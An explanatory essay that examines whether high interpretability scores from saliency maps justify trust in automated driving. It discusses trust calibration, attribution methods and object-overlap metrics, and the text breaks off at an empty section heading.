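# Does a high interpretability score from saliency visualisations justify user trust in automated driving decisions?

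## What would it take for trust in an automated driver to be justified?

Automated driving systems steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle for long stretches, either with nobody at the controls or with a person who only watches. Many of them depend on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, so nobody can simply inspect the network to see why it braked. A saliency map tries to explain such decisions with a picture, usually laid over the camera image, that marks how much each part of the image supposedly influenced the model's output, for example with red over a pedestrian and blue over the sky. Researchers often grade these maps with an interpretability score, a number meant to measure how understandable a model or its explanations are, though different papers compute different things under that name. They often present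 a high score as a reason for users to trust the vehicle.

Some designs need such explanations more than others. A modular system splits driving into stages, so that one part detects cars and lanes, another forecasts where everything will move, and others plan a path and turn it into steering and braking. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, a survey by Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), gives the example of Stanley, which in 2005 became the first vehicle to finish one of the desert races held by the US defence research agency DARPA. Engineers can inspect what passes between the stages, though errors in an early stage spread to later ones. An end-to-end driving model replaces the stages with a single neural network that learns, from recordings of human drivers or in simulation, to turn sensor input directly into a steering command, a path or a driving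 action. The network need not produce a list of detected objects along the way, so an explanation has to come from elsewhere.

### Who is responsible for the driving

*J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, sets out the usual scale of automation. Its six levels, 0 to 5, differ in the roles that the design gives to the person and the system, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is negligent but is still the driver.

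According to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator, a system up to Level 2 may steer, brake and accelerate, but "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4 it drives without a human driver inside a limited service area, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (S&P Global, 2026) reports that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 up, while the driver remains responsible below it. This is one reason carmakers hesitate to offer Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class. In the United States, according to NHTSA, every vehicle on sale needs the driver's full attention at all times, so a private owner who uses automation today is nearly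 always supervising it.

### Four users and what each must decide

A passenger in a driverless taxi decides whether to get in, but has little to decide after that. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of explanation methods, that people in Level 4 and 5 vehicles may have very little insight into decisions that affect their physical safety, and little hope of contesting them. The passenger therefore has to trust the whole system, and mostly has to do so before the ride begins.

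A supervising driver has to decide repeatedly whether to let the system carry on or to step in. The decision is narrower at Level 3, where the driver may do other things but must be ready to take over. How useful an explanation is to the driver depends largely on what the driver has already seen. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian about to cross. If the driver has spotted the pedestrian, an explanation is redundant and may only add to the mental load. Otherwise it is critical to safety, because without it the driver cannot sensibly endorse the braking or override it.

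Remote assistants sit in an office, sometimes in another country, and help a vehicle that cannot resolve a situation. At most companies they do not steer or brake. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven US operators for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and found one exception, Tesla, whose assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. None of the seven would disclose how often its assistants step in. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Waymo's assistants answer requests from the vehicles rather than watching them continuously, and the driving system can use or reject their advice. An assistant therefore has not been following the scene when a request arrives, and must decide what to reply and how far to trust the vehicle's interpretation of the scene.

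The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes an incident that shows why that reply matters. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Markey's office sees the episode as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The industry has started to standardise the assistants' job. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) has published guidance on training remote assistants and designing their interfaces.

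Engineers decide whether a model is fit to release and what to change if it is not. Zablocki and colleagues describe this work as finding the situations in which a model fails, checking that they lie outside the conditions in which the car is supposed to operate safely, and often retraining the model on more examples of them. Because engineers have time and access to the model, they can test an explanation before acting on it, which a driver at motorway speed cannot do. Regulators, courts and insurers also want explanations, mostly to settle who is liable after an accident.

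### Trust and its neighbours

Most of the vocabulary for discussing trust in automation comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the system in control. The two often go together, but other factors also affect reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

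Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, proposed that the choice between manual and automatic control depends on both trust in the automation and self-confidence. A driver who thinks poorly of her own night driving might rely on a system she barely trusts. Researchers therefore cannot use a trust questionnaire to predict how people will use the car, or reliably infer people's trust from their use of it.

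Acceptance is the willingness to adopt and use the technology. Zablocki and colleagues cite an empirical study by Choi and Ji (2015) in which trust was a major factor in acceptance, and this is a large part of why the industry cares about trust. But someone may accept a driverless taxi because it is cheap, without trusting it.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It arises, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Trust plays into it too. In a simulated process-control plant, Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) found that operators used the automation they trusted, and that the more they trusted it the less they monitored it. That is no failing in itself, since watching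 a very reliable machine a little less can be a sensible use of attention. It does mean that anything which raises a supervising driver's trust is liable to lower the driver's vigilance, and somebody has to check whether the car has earned that. (Much of this early evidence comes from simulated plants. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee's thesis, used a pasteurisation plant for its four experiments. How well such results carry over to a family car is an open matter.)

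Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

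Besides the right average level of trust, Lee and See ask for resolution, meaning that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust should attach to the particular function and moment. Suppose a system copes well on a clear motorway and badly in fog. A driver who gives it the same middling trust in both conditions may trust it the right amount on average, but too little on the motorway and too much in fog. From here on, calibrated trust means trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand.

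Justified trust requires more than calibration, because a person's trust can match a system's reliability by luck. A passenger who trusts a safe car because its screen has pleasant colours has about the right amount of trust, but no good reason for it. She would have trusted a dangerous car with the same screen just as much. Justified trust has to rest on evidence that would probably have looked different if the system had been unreliable.

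### Trusting the record and trusting the method

Justified trust could rest on the automation's performance, process or purpose, a division Lee and See adopt from Lee and Moray. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and it matters less in what follows.

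Driving researchers use performance and process, the first two bases for trust, to argue for explanations. Trust based on performance needs a track record, but Zablocki and colleagues note that nobody can list and test every situation a driving model may meet, and they present explanation as a fallback. The hope is that someone who understands how the system works can estimate how it will perform in untested situations. Lee and See allow for this inference from process to performance. The hope is reasonable, and it is the best argument for showing people anything like a saliency map.

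For Lee and See, process concerns whether the algorithms are appropriate, and they observe that operators tend to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand and which "seem capable" of doing the job. The driving survey changes this slightly, so that process-based trust depends on how well the person understands the system's methods. But understanding a method can be a reason to distrust it. For example, someone who learns that a car finds its lane by following the vehicle in front understands the process better but should trust it less.

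Zablocki and colleagues write that once a system drives as well as a human, explanations are needed to increase users' trust. Kuznietsov and colleagues instead want explanations to help users calibrate their trust, which will sometimes mean lowering it. An explanation could increase trust without helping users calibrate it.

The timing of an explanation can affect trust without changing how well the car drives. Zablocki and colleagues report experiments by Haspiel and colleagues (2018) and Du and colleagues (2019) in which explanations increased trust more when they came before the vehicle acted than when they came after. An early announcement gives the passenger a prediction to check, but the grounds for trust then come from watching the car do what it announced, and a car can announce a bad manoeuvre and carry it out. False information can also affect trust. People respond more slowly to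 warnings after false alarms, but Lee and See mention a study by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which hearsay that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this slowing.

Zablocki and colleagues warn that when a separate procedure produces an explanation after training, nothing guarantees that the explanation is accurate, and its makers may have selected or tuned it to be persuasive. This warning applies directly to saliency maps.

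### From a high score to a reason for trust

The argument from a high interpretability score to trust in the vehicle has four links, which papers seldom write out in full:

1. The score is high, so the map looks sensible.
2. The map looks sensible, so it shows what the model used.
3. The map shows what the model used, so the model decides for good reasons.
4. The model decides for good reasons, so its decisions are safe enough to rely on.

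Suppose a car slows at a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and the saliency map, which highlights the pedestrian in red, has a high interpretability score.

Whether a high score means a sensible-looking map depends on how the score is computed. It might be the share of the red that falls on cars, people and traffic lights, or an average of volunteers' ratings. How reasonable an explanation looks to people is called its plausibility. Establishing the link between score and plausibility requires a clear account of what went into the score and a check that it agrees with the judgement of people who look at the same maps, preferably people like the intended users.

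A saliency map can look sensible without being faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model relied on to produce its output. Inspecting the map more closely cannot establish faithfulness; that requires changing the model or its input. For example, a tester could remove a pedestrian from the image and check whether the car still slows, then alter a region the map marked as unimportant and check whether the car's behaviour stays the same. The way the map was made also matters, since some methods compute it from the model's internals and others estimate it from outside the model.

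Suppose a saliency map correctly shows that the pedestrian's part of the image drove the decision. The map still doesn't show what the model responded to there. It might have been a bright jacket, which happened to go with braking in the training recordings. The jacket would then be a spurious feature, one that predicts the right action in the training data without being a good reason for it. To rule this out, researchers need to test the model on scenes that have a pedestrian or a bright jacket but not both, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes or a bright jacket hanging on a fence.

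The last link concerns outcomes. A model can slow for the right reason but too late, or handle pedestrians well but roundabouts badly. This link needs evidence from driving records and safety tests of how often, and how badly, the whole vehicle goes wrong in the conditions where the person would rely on it.

Doubt accumulates along the chain. Someone who is 90% sure of each link, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If a link fails, the car may still be safe, and there are other grounds for thinking so, but the score would no longer be one of them.

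Only some users need all four links. The passenger and the supervising driver do, because their safety depends on the conclusion, and the driver needs it to hold for this stretch of road at this moment. A remote assistant who has to say whether a bus has its signals on mostly needs to know what the vehicle has detected and what it has missed. An engineer looking for faults needs the map to be faithful, and may find it most useful when it looks wrong.

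## How is a saliency map of a driving decision made?

To make a saliency map, researchers use an attribution method to score the importance of each part of an input, then draw the scores as a map. Different methods can produce different maps for the same model and image, even when the calculations are correct, because they define "importance" differently. A steering model small enough to work out by hand illustrates this.

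### Three regions and three rankings

Suppose a model steers by the brightness of just three regions of the camera image: the grass verge, a lane marking and a parked car. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The steering angle is in degrees, and positive numbers mean right:

steering = 10 × verge − 6 × marking + 5 × car

In one image the verge has a brightness of 0.4, the marking 0.8 and the car 0.1. The angle is then 4.0 − 4.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, which is almost straight ahead. Three simple methods score the regions like this:

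| Region | Brightness | Gradient | Gradient × input | Change in steering when a grey patch covers the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verge | 0.4 | 10 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| Lane marking | 0.8 | −6 | −4.8 | +1.8 |
| Parked car | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |

The verge has the largest absolute score by gradient, the lane marking by gradient times input, and the parked car by occlusion (covering parts of the image).

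The gradient is the rate at which the steering would change if a region became slightly brighter. Gradient times input is the region's contribution to the steering angle, compared with a black region in the same place. Occlusion replaces the region with mid-grey, a brightness of 0.5, and measures how far the steering moves. The parked car ranks first under occlusion because it is so dark that the grey patch changes it most. With a black patch, the changes would be 4.0, 4.8 and 0.5 in size, and the car would drop from first place to last. So the colour of the patch can determine what the map highlights.

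### Gradients

For a real network with output f and pixels x₁, x₂ and so on, the plain gradient map is

importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A saliency map takes little computation to make. One backward pass through the network, which is also used in training, gives the gradient for every pixel at once, as Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues explain in *More Persuasive Explanation Method for End-to-End Driving Models* (2023).

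A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a model's brake command is twice the visible fraction of a pedestrian, up to a maximum of 1. When the whole pedestrian is in view, the command is at its maximum, and hiding a small part of the pedestrian doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore zero, and the map is blank over the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian made the car brake.

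Integrated gradients is a method that deals with this by starting from a baseline b, an image that stands for missing information and is often plain black. It blends the real image in gradually and adds up the gradients along the way:

importance of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

In the braking example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the blend and 0 for the second, so the pedestrian gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1, the whole brake command. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the output for the real image and the output for the baseline.

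### Grad-CAM and EigenCAM

Many vision models are convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each responding to some pattern the network has learned. Grad-CAM works on the last of these layers. If Aₖ is the k-th feature map, Grad-CAM computes

weight wₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions in the grid

map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

and enlarges the result to the size of the image. It shows where the image contains features that push the chosen output up. The max(0, …) discards whatever pushes the output down, which makes sense for an output such as "cat" but less so for steering, where down means left. In the toy model, the same rule would hide the lane marking, the strongest contributor of all. Anyone using Grad-CAM on a steering angle needs a second map for the opposite direction, or has to keep the negative values.

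EigenCAM has a similar name and produces similar pictures, but it leaves the output out altogether. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and projects them onto their first principal component, the single combination of features that captures most of what the layer contains. If the rows of a matrix A are grid positions and its columns are features, and v₁ is that component, the map is simply

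map = A v₁

This formula does not contain f, so a network that computes steering and braking from the same layer gets one EigenCAM map for both, however different the reasons for the two. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that EigenCAM does not reflect a region's contribution to the prediction. *CAManim* (2023) gives an example in which EigenCAM highlighted the dog in a picture of a cat and a dog, although the class to explain was "cat". EigenCAM summarises what stands out in the network's features, which may well be the pedestrian, but by design it cannot fully explain why the car braked.

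### Covering up patches and objects

Occlusion produces a saliency map without access to the model's internals. A researcher slides a grey patch over the image, runs the model again at each position and records how much the output changes.

Zhang and colleagues adapted this to driving by covering whole objects. For each object O in the image x they fill its bounding box with grey to get a new image x_O, run the driving model on both images, and take

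importance of O = |f(x) − f(x_O)|

The resulting map looks much tidier than a pixel map because the method colours only objects with bounding boxes, such as cars, people and traffic lights. A shadow or a shop window has no box, so the map never colours it, even if the model relies on it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that covering a larger area tends to change the prediction more, whatever the object is. Nearby vehicles have large boxes and usually do matter to a driver, so this bias may make the maps look more sensible than they are.

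A grey rectangle on a road is also unlike anything in the training data, and a model may react to the rectangle itself. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, avoid this by using an image generator to paint plausible background where the object was. Their test model, Alpamayo 1, draws a random sample of future trajectories each time, so they average the samples before comparing. If p̄ₜ is the average position at time step t of T, the importance of an object is

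average deviation = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited image) − p̄ₜ(original image)‖

which is a distance in metres. Size still mattered, though the correlation between an object's area and its score was weak (about 0.25). A bigger difficulty was that the rankings moved around. When they ran the test with three different random seeds, only about 40% of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely takes its cue from one object. Some of the shuffling could equally be sampling noise, because two averages of random trajectories will differ a little even when nobody edits the image.

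Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, divide the image into small regions of similar colour. They then search for a set of regions that keeps the model's trajectory close to the original when the model receives only those regions, and changes it a lot when they are removed. Requiring both guards against some misleading results, such as a set that reproduces the trajectory when the rest of the image would do so just as well. The search is too slow to run during a drive. Even after they sped it up, analysing one driving moment took about 3 to 21 minutes, depending on the model.

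### Attention maps

The methods so far explain a model from outside or after the fact. An attention map is part of the model's own calculation. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built one into a steering network. Their network shrinks each camera frame to 80 by 160 pixels and turns it into a grid of 10 by 20 positions, each described by 64 numbers. A small additional network gives every position a score eᵢ, based on its features and on a memory of earlier frames, and converts the 200 scores into weights:

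αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The model multiplies the features at each position by that position's weight and uses the result to steer. To draw the map, Kim and Canny enlarge the grid of weights eightfold and blur it, so the smooth blobs over lane markings and cars come from a fairly coarse grid.

The attention weights always add up to 1, even on an empty road, so a display that stretches the colours to full range will show a hot spot even if nothing there matters much. A high weight means only that the model passed on more of the features at that position. Later layers may make little use of those features, so Kim and Canny added a filter that covers each highlighted blob and drops those that have no effect on the steering.

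Attention maps can also be hard to read. When *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary visual attention to ChauffeurNet, another driving network, the resulting maps were vague and did not improve the network's interpretability.

### What driving adds

Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, which take one picture and score each label in a list. Driving models work differently, so making a saliency map for one requires extra choices.

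**The output is a quantity.** A steering angle has a direction as well as a size, so strong influences can cancel out, as they did in the toy model. Researchers also have to decide which quantity to explain. Kim and Canny's network predicts the inverse of the turning radius, because the steering angle for the same curve varies from vehicle to vehicle. Newer models plan a whole path, which researchers must reduce to a single number before they can compute a gradient. They might use the path's sideways position after two seconds or the sum of all its coordinates, and the choice can alter the map. Panda and Yang measure how far the path moves, which avoids favouring one direction but doesn't show whether an object pushed the car left or right.

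**There are several outputs at once.** Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, study PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of surrounding objects in place of camera images. It plans speed and path separately. They remove one object at a time and define its relevance as

R = max(change in speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift in path / 1.5 m)

An object counts as relevant if R is above 1. Listing the same objects in a different order changes the planner's output slightly, and the two divisors were chosen so that 99% of these changes were smaller than them. A slow car ahead mostly affects speed on a single-lane road, but on a multi-lane road it may make the planner change lanes with almost no change in speed, so a map of speed alone would not show its effect.

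The input is video, because a single image does not show how fast the gap to the car in front is closing. Models that receive several frames, or keep a memory as Kim and Canny's does, can act on something that is no longer visible, but a saliency map drawn over the current frame cannot show it.

Yang and colleagues pool the regions from six cameras and rank them together, so that importance can be compared between views. If they had scaled each camera's map separately, the hottest spot in the rear view would have looked as important as the hottest spot in front. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found no measurable gradient from the prediction to the rear camera in iPAD, an end-to-end planner, so small changes in that view had no detectable effect on the plan. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that, in twelve test scenes, another planner's attention followed the route instruction.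 The front-left camera received 37% of the attention when the instruction was to turn left and 15% when it was to turn right, while the front-right camera's share rose from 24% to 33%.

Driving models have no neutral baseline image. For a classifier, a good baseline is an image that brings the score for a label down to about zero, meaning no evidence for it. But a steering angle of zero means driving straight on, which is a decision like any other. For models that choose among only three or four actions, Shi, Li and colleagues argue in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions* that a zero score is the wrong target. With three options, pushing the chosen one below a third is enough to change the decision, so they search for a baseline that scores about 0.3 and stays close to the real scene. Their maps then explain why the model preferred this action to the others,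 which is a narrower question than why it produced that score.

### The driving models of 2025 and 2026

Many current driving models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as small patches of an image, and repeatedly uses attention to mix information between them. A vision-language-action model is a large transformer that also handles text. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) describes such a model as one network that takes images from several cameras, generates a chain of reasoning in text and outputs the points of a trajectory. Its example, Alpamayo-R1, combines a general vision-language model with a separate component that generates the trajectory.

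Integrated gradients can be applied to driving models fairly directly, because it only needs a model through which gradients can flow. In *TuringPAI* (2026), the carmaker XPeng applies it to a model that takes images from seven cameras and plans the next six seconds of driving as 72 points. XPeng wanted to know whether a version of the model that compresses its visual input still picks up the important cues. In two left-turn scenes, one by day and one by night, the maps for both versions highlighted much the same things, including the car ahead, a cyclist and a traffic signal. The model receives four frames at a time, but the published maps cover only the last, so they don't show any influence of the earlier three. XPeng judged the maps by eye. Their similarity suggests that compression did little damage, but it cannot show that either version's maps are accurate.

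Occlusion also works on transformers because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but each run of a large model takes a lot of compute, and random sampling adds noise. Grad-CAM needs a grid of features, so to use it on a transformer, someone has to choose a layer and arrange its tokens into a grid.

One option is to build the map from attention weights, which a transformer computes anyway. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention units ("heads") in each, so it produces 64 tables of weights for every decision. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compare three ways to combine them. "Last" averages only the heads in the final layer. "Sum" adds up the weights from all heads and layers. "Rollout" averages the heads in each layer, adds a term for the information that bypasses attention, and multiplies the layers together to trace how information travels from input to output. The three methods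 can rank the same objects differently. All of them measure how strongly the network routes information from an object into its output, which Lusvarghi and Gozalvez distinguish from the object's effect on the driving.

In a further step for camera-based models, *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) takes the attention from each planned point to the image patches and averages it over all the points. This average combines the near and far parts of the path, which may depend on different things. Compression makes such maps even harder to interpret. The language part of XPeng's model receives, instead of the original patches, summary tokens that combine information from the whole image and from earlier frames, so attention to one token does not identify a single place in a single image.

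### Naming what matters as well as locating it

A heatmap over a junction may cover both a traffic light and the building behind it, so the viewer has to guess which one affected the decision. Semantic attribution tries to name the object responsible. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, first train an image generator on unlabelled driving scenes. The generator learns to describe a scene as a set of ellipses, or blobs, each with a position, size, angle and appearance, and to redraw the scene from that description. The researchers name each blob by checking which pixels change when it changes and comparing those pixels with existing labels such as "car" or "traffic light". They add directions like "front" and "left" by hand.

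The attribution method is a refined form of integrated gradients. It traces the driving decision back to the pixels and then to the blobs, so it produces a bar chart as well as a heatmap. In the chart for one scene, the road, the left curb and the car in front account for most of the attribution.

In another scene, the chart suggested that a green reflection on a building had contributed to the model's decision to drive on. Shi and colleagues tested this by drawing red circles into the front view across a whole validation set, and 27.6% of the decisions became wrong. This is good evidence that the model reacts to coloured shapes that are not traffic lights. The names call for more caution because they come from the generator and the labels, and the driving model may group things quite differently. A feature that none of the blobs represents cannot get a name.

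Motzkus and Bernhard take their concepts from the driving planner's internal signals. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate these signals into components, and a person names each component after looking at the scenes that activate it most. They can then trace a component back to the camera image. In one scene, a component for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen path straight ahead. An ordinary heatmap might have coloured the markings without showing this negative effect. Some components can't be shown on a heatmap because they may represent the lighting or the weather.

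### Attribution maps and detection overlays

A detection overlay marks the objects a vehicle has detected, usually with boxes or coloured shapes, but doesn't show which of them influenced the driving. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) distinguish such overlays from saliency maps in their classification of visual explanations in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Saliency maps and built-in attention each have their own category, while a map of the road users in a scene falls under "auxiliary information".

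Suppose a car brakes for the vehicle in front while a pedestrian walks along the pavement. The detection overlay marks both, but an accurate attribution map may mark only the vehicle. Now suppose the car fails to slow for someone crossing. A missing box on the overlay suggests that the car did not detect the person. A blank patch on the attribution map could mean the same, or that the model detected the person without this affecting its decision.

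Some studies of in-car displays use the term "saliency maps" for coloured masks that show what the car has detected, rather than heatmaps that show what influenced its decision. A finding about one kind of display, such as that passengers feel safer after seeing it, may not hold for the other.

Whole-object occlusion makes the confusion easier, because its maps also consist of coloured objects. But the outlines of those objects come from outside the driving model. Zhang and colleagues took their boxes from the dataset's annotations, and Panda and colleagues used a separate detector. A brightly coloured cyclist on such a map means that covering or removing the cyclist changed the driving, but the map doesn't show whether the model recognised a cyclist.

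## What does a score based on road objects measure?

Many driving papers score a saliency map by comparing it with labels that show where the cars, pedestrians and traffic lights are. People tend to explain driving in terms of objects, so researchers expect them to find a map sensible if it highlights objects. The scores are also easy to produce, since a simulator or an annotated dataset supplies the labels and nobody has to recruit volunteers. But papers often also treat a high score as evidence of what the model relied on.

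### Four ways to measure the overlap

Driving researchers have borrowed three of these scores from Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*. Let G be the set of pixels inside labelled objects (the "ground truth") and S the set of pixels that the map marks as important. Most heatmaps are continuous, so researchers first choose a threshold and count everything above it as marked. The scores are then

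intersection over union = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground-truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Ground-truth coverage is the share of the object area that the saliency map marks. Saliency coverage is the share of the marked area that lies on objects. Intersection over union is high only when the two areas nearly coincide.

Suppose an image has 100 cells and a pedestrian fills 4 of them. One saliency map marks 10 cells, including 3 of the pedestrian's, and another marks 50, including all 4.

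| Map | Intersection over union | Ground-truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cells marked, 3 on the pedestrian | 3/11 = 0.27 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| 50 cells marked, 4 on the pedestrian | 4/50 = 0.08 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/50 = 0.08 |

The second map is better if judged only by ground-truth coverage, even though it marks half the image. Lowering the threshold can never reduce this score, and a map that marks the whole image always gets 1.00.

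The objectification degree needs no threshold. Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints*, define it as

objectification degree = importance of all pixels on objects / importance of all pixels

If the first map gives the three pedestrian cells an importance of 0.9 each and the other seven marked cells 0.1 each, its objectification degree is 2.7/3.4 = 0.79, much higher than its saliency coverage of 0.30. If a map spreads importance evenly over the whole image, its score equals the share of the image that the objects fill. That share is 0.04 here but might be 0.40 in a traffic jam, so a score of 0.40 means little unless the reader knows how crowded the scenes were.

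*Score-CAM* (2019) used the same kind of share to test maps for image classifiers. In that setting, the label identifies the object that should matter, so a map explaining "dog" should highlight the dog. Driving data rarely include such labels. The objectification degree counts every object, so importance on a parked car across the street raises it just as much as importance on a child stepping into the road.

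Boggust and colleagues designed their scores mainly for sorting images so that a person could find the ones worth examining. For example, high ground-truth coverage with low saliency coverage picked out a classifier that recognised a streetcar partly from the tracks. High intersection over union could accompany a wrong answer, as when a classifier relied on the right pixels but labelled a moped a motor scooter. In one trial, a dermatologist who reviewed a skin-cancer classifier's decisions sorted in this way concluded that the model should be discarded, because so many decisions depended on surrounding skin or image artefacts. Boggust and colleagues also advise against comparing scores across attribution methods, because methods that mark continuous regions often score higher than those that mark scattered pixels.

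### A perfect score without a driving model

Suppose someone runs an accurate object detector on the camera image and presents its output as a "saliency map". Every marked pixel lies on an object and every object is fully marked, so all four scores are 1.00. This map doesn't depend on the driving model, so replacing the model with a program that steers at random would not change the scores.

The scoring formulas use only the saliency map and the object labels, so any connection to the driving model has to come from the method that produced the map. A high score therefore shows that the map agrees with the labelled objects, which is at best a sign of plausibility.

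A faithful map can also score badly. A model that keeps its lane on an empty road should rely on the lane markings, but if the labels cover only road users and traffic lights, the map's saliency coverage is zero. The score therefore depends heavily on which objects are labelled. Zhang and colleagues include lanes, so this map would score better with their labels.

An unreadable map does not imply bad driving either. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the maps from CIL++, an existing driving model, were far from readable even when the model drove perfectly.

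### A model that scored higher and drove better

*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) gives the most direct argument that interpretability goes with safer driving. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn started from TCP, a model that learns to drive in the CARLA simulator by imitating an expert driving program. Its inputs are images from one front camera, the car's speed and navigation instructions. They added a diversity loss, a term in the quantity minimised during training, to make the network's feature maps respond to different parts of the image.

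For each feature map, they convert the activations into positive shares that add up to 1 over all positions. They then scale the shares by the map's average activation relative to that of the strongest feature map. If ŝˡᵢⱼ is the result for feature map l at position (i, j), the loss is

L = − Σᵢⱼ maxₗ ŝˡᵢⱼ

In an image with only two positions, two equally strong feature maps could both respond only on the left. The largest values at the two positions would then be 1 and 0, and the loss would be −1. If one map responded on the left and the other on the right, both largest values would be 1 and the loss would be −2. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the maps to respond at different positions. The formula contains no object labels, which counts in the study's favour, because any rise in an object-based score would not come simply from training on that score.

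Mirzaie and Rosenhahn drew saliency maps for both models with EigenCAM and compared them with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. These are the averages over all four categories in four simulated towns:

| Town | Ground-truth coverage, TCP | Ground-truth coverage, with diversity loss | Saliency coverage, TCP | Saliency coverage, with diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
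| 01 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 02 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 03 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 05 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Saliency coverage of pedestrians rose most, from 0.07 to 0.60 in Town 01, but overall intersection over union stayed at 0.01 or 0.02. Both measures fell for traffic lights in Towns 01 and 02.

The new model also drove better. On the LAV routes, a set of test drives in two of the towns, its average driving score over five runs was 61.9 out of 100, up from 53.1. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Most of the gain came from completing more of the route, which rose from 88% to 98%, while the infraction factor rose only from 0.60 to 0.63. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, as did collisions with fixed objects.

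Stop-sign violations, however, rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to speed. Most stop signs on these routes are painted on the road and come into view late, and the simulator counts a stop only if the car slows enough in a small zone. The hesitant TCP model slowed enough there more often by accident. This explanation is plausible, but stop signs were not among the four scored categories, so the interpretability scores could not have revealed the problem.

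Some of the improvement on the LAV routes may reflect selection. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn chose among their top three saved versions of the model by driving them on the validation routes. They also tried six weights for the diversity loss on the LAV benchmark, and four of these gave driving scores below TCP's 53.1, with the lowest at 42.9. The public CARLA leaderboard is a cleaner test because its 100 routes are secret. There the new model scored 70.7 and their reproduction of TCP scored 58.6, with the same rate of stop-sign violations. This 12-point gap still needs some caution because reported scores for TCP vary widely. Its developers reported 69, while another group's reproduction reached 48.

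### Did the maps just get bigger?

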